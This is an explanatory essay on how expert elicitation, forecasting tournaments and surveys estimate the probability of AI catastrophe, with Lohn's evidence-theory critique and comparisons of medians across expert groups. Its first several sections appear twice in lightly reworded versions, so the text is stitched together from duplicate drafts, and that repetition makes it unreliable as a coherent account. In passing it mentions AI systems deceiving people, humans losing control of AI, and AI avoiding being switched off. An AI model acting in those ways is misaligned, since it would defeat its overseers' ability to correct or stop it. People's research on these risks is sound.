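# Structured expert elicitation of AI catastrophe risk across countries

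## What structured expert elicitation is and why it is used for AI risk

Structured expert elicitation is a way of asking experts for probabilities or quantities under a fixed, documented procedure, so that others can check how the answers were produced. Agencies use it when they must make decisions before the data exist. Researchers now use it to estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, which matters to governments considering AI regulation and diplomats drafting AI treaties.

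An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and laboratory tests help only in part. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's score on a test of hacking skill, for example, measures a source of danger but doesn't show who would use the model or against what target. They consider tests in near-real conditions intractable, so they name expert elicitation as one of two main ways to work without data. The other is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random samples from probability distributions that experts may also have to supply.

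*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one such exercise. In late 2025 an international panel of 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. Their ratings included the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they do now. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

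### What the numbers mean

A probability can describe a frequency. For example, a fair die lands on six in about a sixth of many throws. It can also describe a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something given her evidence. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 10% should think $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Two careful people can hold different degrees of belief about the same event, and either may later change her mind. The scientific committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union's food-risk assessor, accepts this. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) call uncertainty "personal and temporal" and say there is no single true uncertainty for assessors to find.

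Experts on catastrophe often give very small probabilities, which are easier to compare as odds. The odds of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p / (1 − p). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

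An expert who raises her probability estimate from 0.1% to 1% has changed her mind a great deal, while one who goes from 50% to 50.9% has hardly changed hers, though both added 0.9 percentage points. The log-odds scale reflects this difference better, since the first expert moved by 2.31 on it and the second by 0.04.

The choice of how to summarize a group's answers also matters more here than in most surveys. If five experts give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 5%, the median (the middle answer) is 1% and the mean (the average) is 1.9%. If the last expert says 60% instead of 5%, the median is still 1%, but the mean rises to 12.9%. The mean is useful to a planner who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants to weigh expected losses, while the median better shows what a typical expert thinks. Saeri and colleagues report means, so a minority with very high answers can raise their figures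 well above the median.

Organisers usually ask experts for quantiles, rather than a single number, when the question is about a quantity such as the cost of the worst AI incident of the next five years. An expert might give $200 million as her 5% quantile, $3 billion as her 50% quantile and $80 billion as her 95% quantile. This means she believes there is a 5% chance that the true cost will be below $200 million, an even chance that it will be below $3 billion, and a 5% chance that it will be above $80 billion. Over many questions, the truth should fall between her outer quantiles about 90% of the time. If it does so much less often, she is overconfident.

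### Polls, tournaments and elicitations

A poll asks many people the same question once and reports the distribution of answers. Respondents need not give reasons or look at anyone else's, and the result depends on who replies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention this last criticism of the AI Impacts survey, a poll on progress in AI.

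In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score participants on accuracy. This works well for elections and wars but badly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute addressed this problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants also spent months trying to change one another's minds, so the distinction between a tournament and a structured elicitation is not sharp. Elicitations differ in that the organisers decide the definitions, the order of the rounds and the method of combining answers beforehand, and publish them with the result.

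These exercises draw on domain experts, whom the organisers pick for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, who are generalists picked for their record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The term "superforecaster" comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

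Researchers have not settled whether to prefer domain experts or trained forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which trained forecasters did better than domain experts. For medicine, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends people with real knowledge of the quantity over people with training in probability. The same study found little empirical evidence for almost any of the choices an organiser must make, so its recommendation rests partly on principle.

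### Where the method comes from and how it runs

Other fields have used elicitation for decades. The nuclear power industry relies on expert judgement, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites this as a precedent for doing the same with AI. Climate scientists have put probabilities on future climate change since at least the 1990s, and *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* describes such studies as "important barometers of scientific knowledge". In food safety, the standard text is EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) describes how EFSA trains its staff and experts from member states to apply it. Officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used a version of expert elicitation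 during the volcanic eruption that began in 1995, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019).

The details vary, but the steps come in much the same order.

1. The organisers write the questions. Each question needs a defined event, a threshold and a date, and even a careful definition leaves gaps. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths and $100 billion in losses on the same rung of their severity scale, and they concede that experts may have pictured different harms when they answered.
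2. They choose the experts, and with them the mix of disciplines, employers and countries.
3. They run the rounds. Experts answer alone first, then learn what the others said and why, and may revise. In the Delphi method all of this is anonymous.
4. They decide how much each expert's answer counts, either by treating everyone alike or by giving more weight to those who did well on test questions.
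5. They combine the answers into one figure by some form of averaging, or decide to leave them apart.
6. They report the result, with the spread of answers and the reasons. Benford and colleagues add that assessors must describe in words, beside the number, any uncertainty that they could not quantify.

When the experts come from rival states, one government can accuse another of biasing the result at any step, so the organisers need agreement on the procedure before they ask anyone for an estimate.

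An elicitation on AI can also ask about something much smaller than a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues describe a study in which Malcolm Murray showed cybersecurity specialists a series of increasingly hard tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one particular step of a cyberattack. The tasks gave the specialists something concrete to reason from. But someone still has to link the steps that lead to harm, and a mistake about how one step depends on another carries through to the final estimate.

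### The charge of false precision

Many critics object to asking experts for these probabilities at all. A figure like 21.5% looks like a measurement, and its precision misleads readers if no evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who press this objection hardest, see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, but none are similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to derive the number from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the many small ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to point to the forecaster's track record.

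A forecaster's good record on ordinary events gives a government very little evidence about whether the forecaster inflates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. To show with 95% confidence from their scores that this forecaster is worse, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score, the two common ways of grading forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that if a state restricts what people may do based on a probability, it has to be able to explain that probability to them.

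Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, makes a different criticism. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he argues that a single number mixes up randomness and ignorance. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI apocalypse.) He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A sensible estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But the true probability could be as low as 1/6, if none of the hidden sides has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all three do.

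Lohn calls the second figure Belief and the third Plausibility. Both come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that Glenn Shafer set out in 1976. An expert splits her confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C. Plausibility is 1 − N, the share of confidence that the evidence has not ruled out. For the die, the three parts are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the probability, C / (C + N), is again 1/3.

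This matters because very different states of mind can produce the same probability. In an earlier study, a group of people worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn notes that 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], an expert who knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe unlikely, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], an expert who knows almost nothing. The two groups could even have had the same Belief, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle this. If the sceptics' parts were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about the case against it.

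Ignorance also affects the result when an analyst combines two experts' judgments. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%, on independent evidence. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32, higher than either expert's, because each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe happening, the combined Belief is 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule for handling their conflict.

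Lohn converts the three parts back to a probability by dividing C by C + N, which assumes that the hidden sides of the die resemble the ones you have seen. Splitting the unknown half evenly between star and blank would instead give 5/12, about 42%. For the expert who knows almost nothing, the same change would move the answer from 25% to about 50%. The conversion is therefore less reliable than it looks. I think this also supports his larger point, because when ignorance is large, the stated probability depends mostly on how a person divides the unknown part.

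## What structured expert elicitation is and why it is used for AI risk

Structured expert elicitation is a way of asking experts for probabilities or quantities under a fixed, documented procedure, so that others can check how the answers were produced. Agencies use it when they must make a decision before the data exist. Researchers now use it to estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, which matters to governments considering AI regulation and diplomats trying to write AI treaties.

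An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers. AI catastrophes have no such record, and laboratory tests help only in part. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's score on a test of hacking skill, for example, measures a source of danger but not who would use the model or against what target. They consider tests in near-real conditions intractable, so they name expert elicitation as one of two main ways to work without data. The other is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random samples from probability distributions that experts may also have to supply.

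In one such exercise, reported by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an international panel of 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. Among other things, they estimated the chance that each risk would lead within five years to a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies carry on as they do now, the panel put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

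### What the numbers mean

A probability can describe a frequency, such as a fair die landing on six in about a sixth of many throws. It can also describe a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something given her evidence. Someone who believes in this sense that an event has a 10% chance should think it fair to pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Two careful people can hold different degrees of belief about the same event, and either may later change her mind. The scientific committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union's food-risk assessor, accepts this. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, call uncertainty "personal and temporal" and say there is no single true uncertainty for assessors to find.

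Experts on catastrophe often give very small probabilities, which are easier to compare as odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p / (1 − p). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

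An expert who raises her estimate from 0.1% to 1% has changed her mind a great deal, while one who goes from 50% to 50.9% has hardly changed hers, although both estimates rose by 0.9 percentage points. The log-odds scale reflects this difference better, since the first estimate rises by 2.31 and the second by 0.04.

The way a group's answers are summarized also matters more here than in most surveys. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 5%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, and the mean, or average, is 1.9%. If the last expert said 60% instead of 5%, the median would still be 1%, but the mean would be 12.9%. A planner who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants to weigh expected losses has reason to use the mean, while the median is better for showing what a typical expert thinks. Saeri and colleagues report means, so a minority with very high answers can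 pull their figures up.

When experts estimate a quantity, such as the cost of the worst AI incident of the next five years, organisers usually ask for quantiles, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain the expert is. An expert might give $200 million as her 5% quantile, $3 billion as her 50% quantile and $80 billion as her 95% quantile. She believes there is a 5% chance that the true cost will be below $200 million, an even chance that it will be below $3 billion, and a 5% chance that it will be above $80 billion. Over many questions, the true value should fall between her outer quantiles about 90% of the time. If it falls there much less often, she is overconfident.

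### Polls, tournaments and elicitations

A poll asks many people the same question once and reports the distribution of their answers. Respondents don't have to give reasons or consider anyone else's. The result also depends on who replies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention this complaint about the AI Impacts survey, a poll on progress in AI.

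In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score participants on accuracy. This works well for elections and wars but badly for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute addressed this problem by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants also spent months trying to change one another's minds, so the distinction between a tournament and a structured elicitation is not sharp. An elicitation differs in that the organisers fix the definitions, the order of the rounds and the method of combining answers beforehand, and publish them with the result.

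These exercises draw on domain experts, whom the organisers pick for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, who are generalists picked for their accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The term "superforecaster" comes from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

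Researchers have not settled whether to prefer trained forecasters or domain experts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite past research in which trained forecasters did better. For medicine, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* instead recommends people who know about the quantity being estimated over people trained in probability. The study found little empirical evidence for almost any of the choices an organiser has to make, so its recommendation rests partly on principle.

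### Where the method comes from and how it runs

Other fields have used elicitation for decades. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the nuclear power industry's reliance on expert judgement as a precedent for using it with AI. Climate scientists have put probabilities on future climate change since at least the 1990s, and *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* describes such studies as "important barometers of scientific knowledge". The standard text in food safety is EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) describes how EFSA trains its staff and experts from member states to apply it. A version of the method supported decisions during the 1995 to 2018 volcanic eruption on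 the Caribbean island of Montserrat, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019).

The details vary, but the steps come in much the same order.

1. The organisers write the questions. Each question needs a defined event, a threshold and a date, and even a careful definition leaves gaps. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths and $100 billion in losses on the same rung of their severity scale, and they concede that experts may have pictured different harms when they answered.
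2. They choose the experts, and with them the mix of disciplines, employers and countries.
3. They run the rounds. Experts answer alone first, then learn what the others said and why, and may revise. In the Delphi method all of this is anonymous.
4. They decide how much each expert's answer counts, either by treating everyone alike or by giving more weight to those who did well on test questions.
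5. They combine the answers into one figure by some form of averaging, or decide to leave them apart.
6. They report the result, with the spread of answers and the reasons. Benford and colleagues add that assessors must describe in words, beside the number, any uncertainty that they could not quantify.

When the experts come from rival states, one government can accuse another of biasing the result at any step of the elicitation, so the organisers need agreement on the procedure before they ask anyone for an estimate.

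An elicitation on AI can also ask about something much smaller than a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues describe a study in which Malcolm Murray showed cybersecurity specialists a series of increasingly hard tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one step of a cyberattack. The tasks gave the specialists something concrete to reason from. But estimating the risk of harm still requires linking the steps into a chain, and a mistake about how one step depends on another carries through to the final estimate.

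### The charge of false precision

Some critics object to asking experts for these probabilities at all. A figure like 21.5% looks like a measurement, and its precision misleads readers if no evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of these critics, see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, but no cases are similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to derive the number from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids hit from the many small impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to point to the forecaster's track record.

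A government can learn very little from a forecaster's good record on ordinary events about whether that forecaster inflates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. To show from their scores that she is the worse forecaster, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score, two common ways of grading forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state that restricts what people may do because of a probability has to be able to explain that probability to them.

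In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that P(doom), slang for a person's probability of an AI apocalypse, mixes up randomness and ignorance in one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third of the sides you have seen have a star, so 1/3 is a sensible probability of rolling one. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so you can be confident of a star only to the degree 1/6. All three hidden sides could also have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6.

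Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility. Both terms come from evidence theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. An expert splits her confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. For the die, the three parts are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the probability is C / (C + N), which again gives 1/3.

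Experts in very different states of mind can give the same probability. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of people worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn notes that 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the numbers represent the case for catastrophe, the case against it, and ignorance. That expert admits no ignorance and thinks catastrophe unlikely. It could also come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], an expert who knows almost nothing. The two groups could even have had the same Belief. If the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about the case against it. The study did not ask them the questions that would settle this.

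Ignorance also affects the result of combining two experts' judgments. Suppose two experts with independent evidence assign 15% and 20% of their confidence to a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 0.32, higher than either expert's alone, because each has some evidence for it and neither has any against it. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe happening, the combined Belief is only 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule for handling their conflict.

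Lohn's method for turning the three parts back into a probability has a weakness. Dividing C by C + N assumes that the hidden sides of the die resemble the ones you have seen. Someone who instead split the unknown half evenly between star and blank would get 5/12, about 42%. For the expert who knows almost nothing, the same change would move the answer from 25% to about 50%. The conversion is therefore less reliable than the formula makes it look, but this also supports his larger point that when ignorance is large, the stated probability depends mostly on what a person assumes about the unknown part.

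He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. He admits that the answers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable, that analysts have less practice in giving them, and that different rules for combining them can lead to strange results. Few risk managers currently work this way. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, find that probabilistic methods still predominate, although they judge evidence theory and related methods better suited to gaps in knowledge.

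Defenders of probability estimates usually reply that governments have to rank dangers with or without numbers, since money and attention that go to AI do not go to pandemics or asteroids. Benford and colleagues prefer probability because decision-makers need to know the relative likelihood of possible outcomes, and because words are ambiguous and tend to bring in value judgements. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus makes a similar case against Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. Two people can both call a risk small when one means one in a million and the other means one in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but "negligible" is itself a vague probability.

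A ranking of AI risks is also easier to defend than estimates of their size, because it stays the same if experts exaggerate every risk by the same factor. But they may well exaggerate some risks more than others. Touzet and colleagues warn that a recent, vivid failure can lead an expert to rate one risk higher at the expense of less vivid ones. Rankings can also be uncertain. Saeri and colleagues give overlapping 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive races between developers (12.0% to 21.6%). These intervals describe how precisely the panel's average is known, not how close it is to the truth.

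The reply is weakest when a regulator compares the number with a fixed limit. Touzet and colleagues sketch such a system, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a tolerance threshold that society has set in advance. In that system, a panel whose estimates are ten times too high or too low can give the wrong verdict even if it ranks the risks perfectly. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) treats expert probabilities as an addition to other evidence, and separates topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. The critics put AI catastrophe in the second group, while those who run elicitations assume that at least parts of it, such as the single steps in Murray's cyberattack study, belong in the first.

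## How estimates of AI catastrophe differ between expert communities

Estimates of AI catastrophe depend on which experts are asked. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. In February 2026 the median among 59 leaders in AI safety was 25%. Some of the gap comes from the wording, because the safety leaders were asked about either extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them. But groups that answered the same question under the same rules have also given medians that differ by a factor of eight.

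### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows the cleanest comparison, because superforecasters and AI experts answered identical questions over the same months. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom about 30 specialised in AI. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the two headcounts the other way round, but the accompanying table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.)

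Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another mixed team's arguments. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued written explanations. They defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. The relative gap was a little wider for extinction by 2100, where the AI experts' median of 3% was about eight times the superforecasters'. It was much wider for extinction by 2030, where the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, 200 times as high.

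These medians come from the end of the tournament, after four months of discussion that did little to close the gap. The organisers concluded that few participants had changed their minds. In their written explanations, doubters argued that even a very capable AI would fail at the logistics of killing everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that there were many possible methods, such as engineered pathogens or attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might only have to succeed once.

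Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, the skill the tournament rewarded on questions beyond 2030, tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, below the median for all superforecasters. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, and if the link also holds for long-range ones, the lower estimates deserve more trust. But superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and this may be because they are a small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

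The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was that superforecasters, after the tournament, put AI second to nuclear weapons when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers.

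### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round. Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. About 18,500 people had working email addresses, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied.

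Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, with no time limit, and had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The second added "within the next 100 years" and also had a median of 5%. The third asked specifically about people being unable to control advanced AI and had a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so if respondents had been consistent with one another, the third version's median would have been no higher than the first's.

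AI Impacts ran the 2024 round in December of that year but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On the question with no time limit, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

The doubled median makes the change look bigger than it was. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, 51% did so across all three versions. Respondents seem to favour round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few more of them answer 10% or higher. The mean rose by only two percentage points.

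*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at two big machine-learning conferences. They considered a future in which machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median researcher gave a 2% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In surveys by a different team, AI Impacts, respondents gave 5% in both 2016 and 2023 on a similar question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

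### The LEAP panel and the safety leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions in each wave. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. For wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the organisers used almost the same definition of catastrophe as in the 2022 tournament.

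The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The probabilities of a catastrophe by 2030 are 0.08% and 1%. The median expert also attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario, and about two-thirds in the rapid one.

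The safety leaders' survey used a very different group, 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security who had agreed to have their answers made public. The summit is for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Their mean estimate was 34% and their median was 25%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Nine gave 70% or more.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
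|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
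| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

Only rows that describe the same event can be compared directly. Saeri and colleagues' estimates from 272 experts don't belong in the table because they concern much smaller catastrophes within five years.

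The 2022 tournament and LEAP both ask about the same event and date. A LEAP expert who is unsure how fast AI will progress should give an overall probability between her answers for slow and rapid progress. For the typical expert on the panel, that is between about 2% and 10%. This range is below the 2022 estimate from the tournament's AI experts, and its low end matches the superforecasters' estimate. Many LEAP panelists don't build AI, which may explain some of the difference, but the Institute's summary doesn't break the answers down by profession.

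The order of the groups reverses when the harm is much smaller. LEAP also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters expect AI to do serious damage, but they seem to doubt that it would kill a tenth of humanity. A panel that asked only about extinction would miss how much the groups agree on.

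### Self-selection

People who think AI poses little danger rarely choose careers in AI safety, so a meeting of AI safety leaders will include few of them, as the organisers of the February 2026 survey acknowledged. The survey's 25% figure is a good measure of what people in that community believe, but a poor measure of what AI experts in general believe.

Self-selection can also have a large effect when no careers are at stake. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, they gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts surveys, against 16.2% for AI Impacts' researchers in 2023. The comparison isn't exact, because the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had advanced for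 more than two years. Still, it would be surprising if those changes alone tripled the answer.

It is harder to judge whether self-selection also inflates the AI Impacts figures, because 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 and 90% of those invited in 2024 didn't reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. It adds that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, which suggests that few left in protest when it did. The median estimate was also still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the *FAQ* treats these people as unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI.

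The last argument is the best of these. It rules out that the 5% came from a group of strongly worried respondents. It doesn't show what the people who never replied think, since they could differ from even the least interested respondents. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, but only 12 did. Two of them mentioned not wanting to contribute to the consequences they expected from such research.

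AI Impacts found that some groups were less likely to reply. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have moved the results much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite worry, that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Nobody has measured which bias is bigger.

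### Familiarity with the arguments

Another explanation is that people who give low estimates haven't come across the case for concern. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

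The AI Impacts data point the same way, though less strongly. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. (Another table in the same paper has a far starker split, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second putting more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Those shares are hard to square with the 38% reported for the whole sample, so the medians are safer evidence.)

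Neither result shows that learning the arguments raises anyone's estimate. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about the dangers of AI because they were already worried. The 2022 tournament is a better test, since its superforecasters spent months reading and debating the case for concern and still ended up at 0.38%. Worried people and sceptics also remained far apart after the Institute's later collaboration, which had 22 participants. Some AI researchers may give low estimates because they don't know the arguments, but that can't explain the superforecasters' low estimates.

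### The wording of the question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of people who already fear an AI apocalypse. If he is right, sceptics may have stayed away, and those who took part may have given higher estimates than they otherwise would have.

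AI Impacts replies to complaints of this kind that half of its respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. This reply addresses the order of the questions better than their premises. One question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which a sceptic might reasonably object to. But the three extinction questions made no such assumption, and their medians were the same or higher, so this premise, at least, doesn't seem to have raised the estimates.

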